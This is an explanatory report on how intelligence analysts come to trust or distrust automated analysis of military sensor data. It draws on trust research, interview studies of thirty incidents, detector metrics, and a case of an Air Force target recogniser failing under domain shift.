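# Trust in automated analysis of military sensor data

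## Sensor data, automated processing and the meaning of trust

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the collection of information by sensors and people, and the use of that information in military decisions. The sensors include cameras on drones and satellites, radars, and receivers that intercept radio signals. People once interpreted all the sensor data themselves. Armed forces now use automated analytics for a growing share of this work. Automated analytics is software that detects, classifies, combines or reports on sensor data with little or no human work on each item. An analyst interprets the data and is responsible for the judgment that reaches a commander or policymaker. Analysts increasingly see a machine's output before they look at the image or signal behind it.

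Analysts must decide whether they trust the output of automated processing enough to act on it. They may leave a missile launcher free to fire if they ignore a correct detection, or help send a strike to the wrong building if they accept a wrong one. Psychologists and engineers studied the same kind of choice in cockpits, factories and ships long before it arose in intelligence work, and military researchers have adopted much of their vocabulary.

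### From the sensor to the commander

*On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems in Low-UDR Operations* (Schaffner, 2016) sets out the usual American description of the work as a chain of tasking, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination. Tasking means deciding where to point a sensor. Collection records the signal, and processing turns it into something a person can examine. Exploitation extracts meaning from the processed data, and dissemination delivers the result to whoever needs it.

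In *Rethinking the Information Paradigm*, Kemp (2018) describes how an aircraft photographs an area and sends the image by datalink to a ground station, where an analyst begins to examine it. For live drone video, the analyst may type comments into a chat window or speak over the footage. For a still image, the analyst may also take precise measurements and write a detailed report. The results then go to all-source analysts, who compare them with intercepted communications and other intelligence and write a finished assessment for the commander. In 2018 the US Air Force did most of this work at 27 sites around the world. Kemp, a retired Air Force colonel, objected that most of the human labour went into looking at pictures, near the start of the process.

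Software can now take part at every stage. In tasking, the Air Force has experimented with tools that use live data to predict where a sensor should look next, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data* (2026). In exploitation, computer vision detects that an object of interest is present at a certain place and classifies it as a tank, a truck or a launcher. In video, it also tracks the object by linking detections from one frame to the next, so that they count as one moving vehicle. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US military and government, runs a computer-vision programme called NGA Maven. Its software marks objects in imagery and video and alerts analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to the agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

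Schaffner, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, doubted in 2016 that the analysis of drone video would soon be automated. Weather changes the pixels, turbulence moves the camera, buildings and trees hide part of the object, and the people who ordered the flight often cannot define beforehand what they are looking for. He contrasted this with missile-defence radar, which is easier to automate because a few returns are enough to settle one narrow question. Computer vision has since improved enough to remove much of that doubt. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human detection, classification and tracking among the objectives Maven has advanced, though it publishes no test figures with the statement. Schaffner's contrast between narrow and open questions remains useful, since "is there a launcher in this frame?" is much narrower than "what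 is this unit preparing to do?"

Work on the wider question usually starts with data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what is where. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Air Force, examined how fusion could help find, fix and track targets. The US Army tried a broader version during a recent exercise in Europe, using a system that linked information such as shipping activity, power outages and supply deliveries to flag possible military preparations (Dagens, *US Army says it is “drowning in data”, forcing shift to AI*, 2026). Colonel Jeff Pickler, who commands an Army task force there, attributed the gain more to memory than to reading speed, saying that the system keeps context across thousands of reports that analysts would need weeks to reconnect.

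Language models can then draft the report. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* (2026) states that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

The further along the processing chain the software works, the harder its output is to check. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, points out that when a classifier reports a tank, a person can check the sensor data. When a model assesses what the enemy intends, there is often no accessible fact to compare the assessment with, and people tend to judge it by how well it agrees with their own experience. Fused estimates fall in between, and an analyst can check one only if the system keeps links to the source reports.

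### More data than people can examine

The case for automation rests on the volume of sensor data. *Realizing the Potential of Analytics* (Folker and Bressette, 2012) noted that the US Air Force added 375 ISR platforms between September 2001 and 2012, while its total fleet shrank by 500 aircraft. Menthe, Cordova and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, wrote in *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012) that the service had begun the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq with a handful of aircraft able to deliver video and now had hundreds. By early 2016, according to Kemp, its drones were flying 60 combat air patrols a day, with plans for 90. Lieutenant General David Deptula, then the Air Force's ISR chief, predicted in 2010 that the service would soon be "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* took up the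 phrase, and Army officers still repeat it.

In the early 2010s, Deptula's successor, Larry James, said two airborne video systems, Gorgon Stare and Blue Devil, together produced 53 terabytes a day, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He equated that to 12 years of video and said all the service's high-definition systems produced the equivalent of 80 years of video a day. Eighty years is about 29,000 days, so watching one day's video at normal speed would require about 29,000 people working around the clock, or some 88,000 working eight-hour shifts.

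RAND's much-quoted estimate of the analysts required is of the same order. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let the Machine do It*, James cited it as more than 100,000 by 2016. In October 2013, the magazine put it at 110,000 additional people unless the service improved its automated tools and changed its methods. *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield* (Convery, 2021) quotes Robert Cardillo, a former NGA director, as saying that exploiting 20 years of expected commercial satellite imagery by hand would take eight million analysts. Nobody proposed hiring this many people, and the figures are best read as an argument that looking at everything by hand had become impossible.

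In May 2025 the NGA's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency held more than 290 petabytes of data on Amazon's cloud (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The agency delivered more than 325 million unclassified images in 2024, according to Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. His successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, told Congress in April 2026 that the agency's data intake would more than triple by fiscal year 2032. The written statement, Bredenkamp (2026), in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, does not give the number of analysts, but it explains that they cope with the volume by using computer vision to pick out objects and then using the detections to decide what to examine first.

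The number of those detections has itself become a problem. Whitworth spoke of "millions" a day and of using more AI to sift them. They also go to other platforms, including the Maven Smart System, which US commands use to combine many intelligence feeds and plan strikes. Convery, writing for the research organisation MITRE, had warned that better collection and recognition would increase the amount that analysts must absorb. People no longer have to watch every frame, but they now have a very long list of machine judgments to accept or reject.

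### Veracity

Veracity is the extent to which analysts can rely on data to be true, current and free of deception. Data can lack veracity even when the software that processes them works as intended.

Accurate sensor data can become outdated before anyone acts on them. A mobile missile launcher may stop only long enough to prepare and fire, so Convery calls its location "perishable". A detector can correctly find the launcher in an hour-old image, but a commander who acts on the detection can still strike an empty field.

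Missing data leave gaps that software or people must fill. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported for fiscal year 2015 that video in the Air Force's ground system kept freezing and degrading, and that an urgent problem report on the video software had been open since June 2014. If one vehicle drives behind a building during such a gap and another drives out, a tracker may treat them as the same vehicle.

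Mislabelled data carry a wrong description. Convery gives the example of an analyst who transposes a digit when typing a latitude or longitude into a database. Software might prevent this error, or might copy it into everything downstream. Wrong labels also do damage earlier, in the examples a model learns from. Warren and colleagues therefore advise the Air Force to build its datasets carefully and attach the right metadata, such as the time, place and sensor used to collect each item. They add that analysts who know the limits of a model's training data can anticipate where the model will go wrong.

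An enemy may also plant false data. *Vulnerabilities and Challenges of Integrating AI into Future Air Force Intelligence Systems* (Hart, 2020) lists altered pixels that make a vision model misclassify an object, inserted sentences that mislead a text model, and fabricated media in public sources. An enemy can also use older methods, such as decoys and jamming. In DefenseScoop's *Too much data, too few analysts*, an article sponsored by the contractor GDIT, John Urby, a former Army analyst who now works for GDIT, describes a constant "push and pull" between detection and deception.

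Fusion helps against some of these faults. If a radar and a camera disagree about a vehicle's position, the disagreement is a warning. But two reports that derive from the same bad entry look like corroboration, and an analyst who receives only the fused result cannot tell whether the reports are independent.

### What a contested environment changes

A contested environment is a setting where an enemy can attack, jam, deceive or cut off sensors, communications and software. Kemp argued that the American ISR system had not developed in such an environment. After 2001 its aircraft could fly wherever commanders wanted a sensor, and its long-distance links carried the results home with little interference. A well-armed state could keep the aircraft out and disrupt the links.

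An adversary can degrade the data that automated analysis relies on. Long-range air-defence missiles may force aircraft such as the U-2 and the RQ-4 to stay too far away for their imaging sensors to be effective. Commanders would then depend more on sensors that pick up radio emissions, and analysts would have to infer a target from scattered signals instead of seeing it in an image. Jamming and intrusion also interrupt the links between aircraft, ground stations and users, so data arrive late or incomplete.

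Automation also reduces the time people have to check its output. Convery reports that in a 2020 Army trial, AI cut the interval between sensing a target and being ready to shoot from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, with a person still approving each shot. This was a single test, not a battle, but 20 seconds is little time to open an image, consider whether the box around the vehicle is right and look for a second source.

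Kemp's remedy was to reverse the order of work, so that machines, some of them aboard the aircraft, would do the early processing and people would come in later. Imagery would be used more to confirm targets than to discover them. This helps where communication links are weak, because sending a short message with a launcher's coordinates takes far less capacity than sending the picture. However, Hart observed that the further analysts are from the source data, the less likely they are to notice that something in it is false. The weak links that make automation most attractive can therefore also keep analysts from getting the imagery they need to check it.

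An enemy also adapts and, unlike the weather, can study which changes degrade a detector most. Folker and Bressette, two Air Force intelligence officers, used the term "analytical agility" for the ability to change one's methods when new evidence arrives, and feared that coded algorithms would lack it. Programmers build in the enemy signatures known at the time. If the enemy then changes its equipment or habits, the software may miss the new pattern or assign it to an old category until someone updates the code.

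### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the most useful definition of trust for these problems. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve that person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be another person or a machine. Vulnerability means exposure to the agent's errors, and it is essential to the definition because an analyst who could verify every detection instantly and without effort would not need to trust the detector.

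Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the act of taking it. Lee and See distinguish trust from both, using an older psychological model in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, in this case acting on a system's output. An analyst may trust a tool but have no time to start it, or doubt it but accept its output because forty alerts are waiting and the shift ends in ten minutes. A count of accepted alerts or active users therefore measures reliance and shows little about what the users believe.

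Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system. Lee and See treat it as the automation's actual capability. Alarcon and Capiola's 2025 paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory, *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, separates the cues a machine provides, such as an explanation of its output, from the perceptions those cues produce in the user, the attitudes that follow, and the decision whether to rely on the machine. This distinction explains how a redesigned screen can raise trust in a model that has not improved.

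In Lee and See's account, people base their trust on three kinds of information: how the system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Convery illustrates the first with GPS, which drivers trust because it works every day, though they never see the calculations. Convery would build trust in intelligence software the same way, by having analysts compare their own findings with the machine's during peacetime until the need to question it subsides. But Lee and See note that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile. A peacetime record also may not show how the software would perform in war. Pfaff further objects that a record of past accuracy gives little support to a forecast or a plan, because nobody can know in advance whether it will prove right. Even afterwards, a plan's failure does not show that a better one was available.

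Lee and See adopt two terms for the ways reliance goes wrong. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills refused to work with automated controllers. Misuse is unwarranted reliance on automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Automation bias, a related term, is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Folker and Bressette warned that this bias grows with the complexity of the machine's task, because users cannot tell what produced the answer.

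Calibrated trust matches the system's ability to do a particular task in particular conditions. An analyst with calibrated trust might accept a detector's count of ships in clear harbour images after a brief look, but inspect every vehicle that the same detector reports under trees. Calibrated trust is different from general suspicion. In one condition of an experiment that Lee and See discuss, participants who scored higher on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, while the others caught 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

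People must also trust a system for the right function. Hart describes a spectral sensor that picks out unusual objects for an analyst to review. If commanders repeatedly order strikes on the anomalies it finds, the people around it may come to treat it as a threat detector, even though the sensor itself has not changed. Their trust would then lack what Lee and See call functional specificity. Lee and See pair this with temporal specificity, which means adjusting trust from moment to moment as conditions alter the system's capability. Temporal specificity matters a great deal when an analyst's sensors are being jammed.

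### How to measure a detector

Calibrating trust requires a measure of capability to compare it with. For a detector, testers run the software on images whose contents they already know and count the objects it correctly reported (true positives, TP), the objects it missed (false negatives, FN), its reports where no object of interest was present (false positives, FP, or false alarms), and the empty cases it correctly passed over (true negatives, TN). Three measures can be calculated from these counts.

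- Detection rate is the share of the objects present that the software reports: TP / (TP + FN).
- False alarm rate is the share of the empty cases in which it reports an object: FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of its reports that are correct: TP / (TP + FP).

Some testers count false alarms per hour or per square kilometre instead, since a large image has no natural number of empty places.

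Precision, the share of a detector's reports that are right, is what an analyst sees in daily work, and it depends heavily on how rare the target is. If 10 of 10,000 image tiles contain a launcher, a detector that finds nine of them and raises a false alarm on only 1 per cent of the empty tiles will produce about 100 false alarms, so roughly one report in twelve will be right. Operators can reduce false alarms by discarding reports with a low confidence score, which is the model's estimate of how likely an output is to be right, but they will also miss some launchers. The same detector would have far higher precision over a base crowded with launchers, so a test score is of little use to an analyst who does not know the mixture of targets and empty ground in the test.

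## Thirty accounts of trust gained and lost in intelligence work

An American aircraft carrier was off the coast of Virginia while its crew completed pre-deployment qualifications. A watch supervisor stepped away for a few minutes. By the time the supervisor returned, a junior watchstander had reported a dangerous aerial threat to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons and defences. The officer nearly ordered the crew to battle stations before realising that the report had to be wrong. The ship's location, the distance to the threat and other intelligence about its whereabouts ruled it out.

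*Trustable AI* (Dorton and Harper, 2021) traces the false report to a setting in the ship's software. The software labelled each track (an object the sensors were following) as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. According to MITRE's *ELATE v1.2* (2024), it did so in every region of the world, so being in home waters made no difference. The watchstander did not know about the setting. The software gave no reason for the label and did not show which signatures it had considered or how it had compiled its list of candidates.

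Nothing had malfunctioned. The designers of a warning system may sensibly choose the worst case, since a missed attack can do far more harm than a false alarm. But the watchstander reported a label that meant "this could be a threat" as if it meant "this is a threat".

The officer stopped trusting the watchstander, the supervisor and the whole section. The watchstander became afraid to make firm calls. The section spent nearly half the deployment making correct reports and answering requests for information before it regained the officer's trust. Dorton and Harper worry that the officer might have hesitated over a real threat in those months. They add that the same mistake could have been much more serious in contested waters or under a less experienced officer, and they recall the USS *Vincennes*, a US Navy cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner.

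The officer distrusted the people involved, although the problem began with a default setting they had not chosen. Their later record showed that they were competent, but a newcomer could still mistake a worst-case label for an identification.

### The interviews

Dorton and Harper, then at the contractor Sonalysts, heard this story while studying how people in intelligence come to trust or distrust AI. The full results appeared in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022). They used the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan described in 1954. The interviewer asks about one past event and reconstructs what happened, instead of asking for general opinions. Dorton and Harper wanted to capture decisions people had made in real operations, with missing information and little time, because these conditions are hard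 to reproduce in a laboratory.

The 30 accounts in Dorton (2022), *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, come from 29 people, one of whom gave two. The participants had planned, collected or analysed intelligence, or had used it to make military decisions, across the US armed forces and intelligence agencies. Each chose an AI tool from their own work and described the event, or series of events, that had made them gain or lose trust in it.

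Dorton and Stanley (2024), in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, printed a shortened version of the interview script, which they used for later work at MITRE. The interviewer first asks about the tool, the participant's training on it and how much harm a failed task would do, on a scale of 1 to 10. The interviewer then spends most of the interview on the incident and ends by asking the participant to look back on it.

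Dorton and Harper took from earlier research about a dozen factors that might influence trust, including reliability, ease of use, security, endorsement by other people and fear of losing one's job to the machine. A research team marked each factor as present or absent in each account. Dorton and Stanley indicate that the coders in the full study worked independently, resolved their disagreements afterwards and calculated how closely they had agreed.

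Explainability and performance were the most prominent factors across the full study, and most incidents in which a person's trust changed involved at least two factors.

### Explanation, usefulness and error

The 2021 article gives early counts from the study for nine stories from naval intelligence. In four of them the participant gained trust, and in five the participant lost it.

| Factor | Trust gained (4 stories) | Trust lost (5 stories) |
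|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 3 | 5 |
| Usefulness | 3 | 3 |
| Errors or false alarms | 0 | 3 |
| Endorsement by others | 2 | 0 |
| Predictability | 0 | 0 |

Explainability appears in eight of the nine stories, but the category is broad. It covers the reasons a machine displays, the user's understanding of how the machine works, and feedback during use. In one story of lost trust, a ship's captain could not tell whether it was safe to override a geospatial tool's navigation advice. In another, search and rescue planners put bad data into a tool and did not know enough about its method to notice that the answers were also bad. Analysts who gained trust said they understood the algorithms, so when an output was wrong, they knew why.

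Only some of these failures call for an on-screen explanation. A few minutes of instruction about the default setting might have been enough for the watchstander, and the rescue planners needed to learn the theory behind their tool. Explanations must also suit the pace of the work. One military system in MITRE's collection of interview evidence gave users all the information behind a decision to declare a contact hostile, but they had little time to search through the parameters for the few that mattered.

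Experiments give another reason for caution about these accounts. People who tell an interviewer that an explanation won them over may accurately report how they felt but not how they acted. National Intelligence University (2023) reported that participants thought they had relied more on an AI agent's advice when it came with a fuller explanation, but they had not. Experienced professionals were more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to see, whichever level they chose. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), an experiment outside intelligence work, explanatory interfaces increased users' understanding and trust, but also their over-reliance.

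Six of the naval stories involve usefulness. One all-source analyst called a tool essential and said the mission would fail without it. Another expected a tool to be useful, but later learned that its designers had built it on bad assumptions, and then saw the answers it gave.

A tool can be useful without being very accurate. MITRE quotes intelligence staff from the full study who came to trust a tool with poor overall accuracy and precision. They had far more data than they could search and cared most about not missing a real threat, so any correct find was a gain. One said, "I had nothing to lose by using the tool." That was reasonable for someone with time to discard the false alarms, but a watchstander with minutes to decide has a good deal to lose.

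Users of one geospatial tool believed its output was correct but could not act on it, because they did not know whether a red area on the map meant "stay out" or "take extra care". Elsewhere, one team built predictive models that performed well with enough data, but real operations could never supply that much, and the programme ended.

Errors and false alarms appear in three of the five stories of lost trust and in none of the others. Dorton and Harper suggest that people may describe an absence of errors as usefulness or reliability, or may not expect error-free tools in such uncertain work. Nobody mentioned predictability. A participant from submarine warfare explained that the work always involves ambiguous information and the tools only make estimates. One user in the full study gained confidence in a poor algorithm because its results were imperfect in a consistent way, so the user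 could tell whether the software was running properly.

Endorsement helped two of the four people who gained trust. One had joined a team that already used the tool, and trusting the team gave this person a little trust in the tool. Relying on colleagues' trust saves time, but it teaches a newcomer nothing about the conditions in which those colleagues came to trust the tool. MITRE also describes users who had stopped using a system after it failed and later assumed, without evidence, that its developers had fixed it.

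### Trusting a tool for part of a job

A signals collector in one of the naval stories knew that a tool was good at giving tips, which draw attention to signals a person might have missed, but poor at classification. The collector trusted it for tips only and changed the workflow to suit. Signals staff quoted by MITRE divided their team's work in the same way, using the software for detection and leaving identification to people.

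This is close to Lee and See's calibrated trust, and it limits the damage from errors. A wrong tip wastes a few minutes, while a wrong identification can be reported up the chain of command as fact, as happened on the carrier. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) describes a similar habit among 15 researchers outside intelligence work. They used AI only for low-stakes tasks, and 11 of them found they had to re-establish their trust by checking repeatedly.

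Such a division of work depends on people being able to see the raw data. Dorton and Stanley interviewed eight more users of AI, four in defence and intelligence, three in aviation and one in healthcare. One interviewee, whose job they do not state, described an upgrade that added AI to a display and removed the raw data. This angered the users, who had watched the raw display for small signs of objects the software had missed, when "something's there but it hasn't tripped the computer". The developers eventually restored the raw data so that users could check the AI as it ran.

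The complaint suggests that a detector's misses are harder for users to catch than its false alarms. A false alarm at least gives the user a report to question, but after a miss, a user without the raw signal has no report and no reason to look. Users of another system, which stayed silent until it found something, at first thought it was broken. They relaxed once they trusted the indicators that showed it was working.

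People who analyse interviews and other texts with language models seem to want the same access. In *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (2025), most analysts judged a tool by the quality of its results and paid little attention to its stated reasoning. Those who knew the limits of language models valued detailed reasoning, but even they preferred to go directly to the data.

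Checking a system takes work, and losing trust in it can add much more. One team in MITRE's collection went through every line of input before running a system that had let them down. Other users found it easier to change one input and see whether the output responded as it should, and a reviewer began to ask for this test routinely.

### The people around the tool

Most research treats trust in AI as a relationship between one user and one machine. Dorton searched the 30 incidents for cases where a user's trust also depended on what other people did with the machine, beyond recommending it. Dorton found 27 such interactions, 17 before the participant used the tool, 7 during use and 3 afterwards. One incident could include several interactions, so other people may have mattered in fewer than 27 of the 30 incidents.

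Seven of the 17 early interactions concerned the data that people put into the system, including the labels on training examples. One participant described a project to train a classifier in which the labellers' skill varied widely and nobody had established the true answers. Only the least experienced people were available for the work. The project's rules also prevented labellers from recording how confident they were or answering "I don't know", so the model was trained on guesses and confident labels as if they were equally reliable. Another participant trusted a system more because a person verified its input data.

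The other ten early interactions concerned the tool's design. Participants trusted a tool more when they knew that users or subject experts had helped develop it, and less when they knew that developers had left users out. One said that the developers understood the mathematics but could not translate it for the people who needed the answers. Another credited former targeting officers with helping to develop the models. Expert involvement suggests that someone asked the right questions, but it is indirect evidence, and an analyst would still need test results to know whether the tool works.

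Dorton found that the most common influence on trust during use was confirmation from people who had reached their own conclusions without the AI, which occurred in four cases. One participant asked another intelligence cell about a threat the software had identified, and the cell confirmed that the threat was in the area. But in another case, analysts at a different organisation said that an output must be inaccurate, and it later proved accurate.

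One user in the full study had much more confidence in a targeting tool because a person had to verify each target it nominated. That confidence is justified only if the person consults other intelligence as well as the tool's label.

In two cases, participants lost trust because their colleagues' expertise was fading. Once they had the AI, junior staff no longer learned to do the analysis by hand and could not tell when the software was going wrong. The senior people who noticed this had learned the work before the tool existed. If nobody replaces them, trust in the tool may well rise only because fewer people can see its errors. Another participant gained trust because a technical expert across the hallway could fix failures quickly.

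Two participants lost trust after use because of what colleagues did with the output. In one office, new users sent their superiors numbers from a tool meant for quick estimates and presented them as fact. The experienced analysts needed a month or more to work out the proper answer, and then had to ask these colleagues to tell their bosses that the earlier figure was wrong. One of the analysts still knew what the tool was good for but no longer trusted how other people used it. The remaining participant had no way to send feedback to the developers.

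Dorton sums up the analysis in a two-line model. In the first line, a user's trust in an AI system, in a given environment, depends on the factors that link the user and the system, such as its reliability and how well the user understands it. The second line adds the ways other people interact with the system. Two analysts with the same software and the same experience of its errors could therefore trust it differently if only one of them knew that trainees had labelled its data. The model is a checklist in mathematical notation, with no weights for the factors and no numerical predictions, and Dorton calls it a "folk theory". In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) agree at least that trust in AI differs between systems, people and contexts.

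Dorton raises the main objection to the model. Bad labels may lower trust simply because they suggest that the system will perform badly, and performance is already in the model's first line. This is persuasive for labelling, where a good test on realistic data could settle the matter. But it does not explain the case of the office that reported quick estimates as fact, because the experienced analysts would have had the same trouble even if the tool had been exactly as accurate as its makers promised.

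### Limits and newer evidence

The evidence comes from 29 people in one country's intelligence services. They chose which events to describe, so the sample favours dramatic events over the many ordinary work shifts in which nobody's opinion changed. They also spoke from memory, knowing how things had turned out. Their accounts can show why their trust in a tool changed, but seldom whether the tool deserved that trust. There were only nine naval stories, so one different interview could have noticeably altered any of the counts.

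The tools also vary in kind, because Dorton and Stanley count rule-based systems as AI. They acknowledge that neither they nor the users always knew what was inside a tool. The carrier's practice of assuming the worst sounds more like a fixed rule than a trained model. Dorton had all 30 incidents by February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release, so the accounts describe detectors, classifiers, search tools and predictive models from before language models became widespread.

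Dorton and Harper also wrote that researchers had not yet dealt adequately with enemy deception. Military users told MITRE's interviewers that they would lose trust in an AI if an adversary could interfere with its sensor data. But when an enemy successfully deceives a sensor, the user sees no sign of it.

Research of this kind is still scarce. In November 2025, Alarcon and Capiola wrote that human-centred work on how users come to trust AI was limited, and *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called for more studies of trust in real working conditions. The newer evidence on intelligence staff consists mainly of arguments, surveys and experiments.

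Concern about fading expertise has grown. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Debora Pfaff (2026) argues that language models affect how junior analysts learn to reason, as well as the ability to spot a machine's errors. Junior analysts learn this skill through long exchanges with mentors, which may become shorter when a model helps to frame the problem and draft the argument. Pfaff, who teaches at the National Intelligence University, also expects analysts under time pressure to accept generated text uncritically. The note presents no new data. Warren and colleagues recommended that the Air Force plan for a loss of sense-making skills as it adopts AI.

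*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst classified 40 images as real or AI-generated, heard a 30-minute talk on the faults typical of generated images, and then classified 40 more. Half of the analysts saw the two sets in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty would not be mistaken for learning. Before the talk, the analysts classified 72 per cent of the images correctly. Members of the public had scored about 75 per cent on the larger collection from which the images came, so the analysts' profession gave them no evident advantage.

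A short lesson on how image generators fail raised the analysts' accuracy in telling genuine photographs from generated images by 9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 15.4. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on genuine photographs and by about 4 points on generated images, though the smaller gain could have been chance. The analysts had been rejecting many authentic pictures, and the lesson made them less suspicious of real ones. This supports the view that users' own understanding matters, whatever a tool displays. However, the pictures were all of people and the analysts had unlimited time, so the figures do not apply to drone video or radar.

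*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of policymakers, military planners and technical experts for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, gives the number of respondents as 111. Sixty-one per cent placed intelligence analysis and threat assessment among the top military opportunities for AI. In their written answers, respondents disagreed about how far to trust an AI's synthesis of many sources. Some expected it to combine more data than any human could, while others insisted that an analyst would have to check the result. Respondents also warned of automation bias and of human skills declining unnoticed.

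These are opinions about AI in general, many of them from people who may never have used an intelligence tool on shift, so they cannot confirm the pattern in the 30 incidents. But several respondents said that the US government lacks the independent capacity to test AI systems before it relies on them, a problem the interviewees could hardly have seen in their own work. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put it, officials must take claims about capability "on faith rather than measurement".

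## An Air Force target recogniser that was confident and wrong

In late 2021 US Air Force general Daniel Simpson, then assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described an experimental target recognition program that performed well until the sensor and the viewing angle changed. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first used data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it was given data from a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

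The program's confidence worried Simpson more than its accuracy. It was right a quarter of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and did not want the Air Force to give up on automated detection.

The software on the aircraft carrier had not shown the watchstander how uncertain its label was. Simpson's program did indicate its uncertainty, but in a way that would have encouraged an analyst to accept the wrong answers.

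Simpson's public account leaves out most of what an engineer would need to judge the test. It does not identify the model, the kind of sensor, the number of images or the number of categories the program had to choose from. The number of categories matters because random guessing among four equally common ones would also be right 25 per cent of the time. "Accurate" could mean that the program found a quarter of the missiles, or that a quarter of its reports were correct. The 90 per cent could be an average of its confidence scores or a rounded impression. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, nobody can tell from the account which change made the program less accurate. Reports also differ on the type of missile. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* refers to surface-to-air missiles, while Defense One refers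 to surface-to-surface ones.

The test is also old. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) linked to the story on 13 December 2021, so the program predates five years of progress in computer vision. Its score does not show how well today's systems perform, but researchers are still working on the kind of failure that Simpson described.

### Domain shift

Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It causes errors because training adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs match the labels on the training images, using any pattern that helps on those images. In oblique views of a single missile, these patterns might include the missile's profile, the length of its shadow and the presence of one long object in the frame.

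Developers then test the model on images they held back from training. If those images come from the same collection, they were taken from the same angle with the same sensor, so the patterns the model learned still work and it scores well. An overhead view removes the missile's profile and shortens its shadow, and the image may contain several missiles. The model still applies the patterns it learned, although they are now missing or mean something else.

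Each example pairs an image x with a correct label y. Training examples follow one probability distribution, p_train(x, y), and examples seen in use follow another, p_use(x, y). Domain shift is any difference between the two. In covariate shift, the images change but the correct label for any given image does not, as with a new camera angle. In semantic shift, new kinds of object appear, such as a missile that was not in the training images. The proportions of the categories can also change, which alters a detector's precision.

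Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, calls a model brittle if it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Defense One quotes her as saying that models become brittle when too much of their training data comes from one vantage point and too little from other angles, distances and conditions. Weather can also make new data differ from the training data, which can affect the accuracy of the Maven Smart System.

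Recent radar research treats the same changes as unsolved problems. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review, describes the statistics of these images as highly sensitive to the sensor, the resolution and the viewing angle. A change in the aircraft's position alone can therefore create a new domain for a model, even with the same vehicle in the same field.

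*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes an experiment that resembles Simpson's change of angle. The researchers used measured and simulated radar images of ten classes of target, then added images of two of those classes taken from a higher elevation. The targets' shadows were shorter in these images, which could shift their signatures away from those the model had learned. For comparison, the researchers included 7,200 ordinary photographs of objects and 7,200 images of random noise. A model should easily recognise noise as foreign, but a familiar vehicle with a shorter shadow is a harder test because the image still looks like valid radar data.

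### Why the right images are scarce

Armed forces cannot easily photograph Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles from many angles, whereas developers of driverless cars can often fix a weakness by collecting more pictures of streets and pedestrians. Defense One points out that a military may also own a great deal of overhead imagery but very little of any other type, because the other types were of no use on the battlefield.

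Simpson's program had the opposite gap, since it failed on the overhead view. The size of an archive therefore matters less than whether it contains the right object, recorded from the right angle with the right sensor. Twenty types of vehicle, five viewing angles, four sensors and five kinds of terrain make 2,000 combinations, and a model may need many examples of each.

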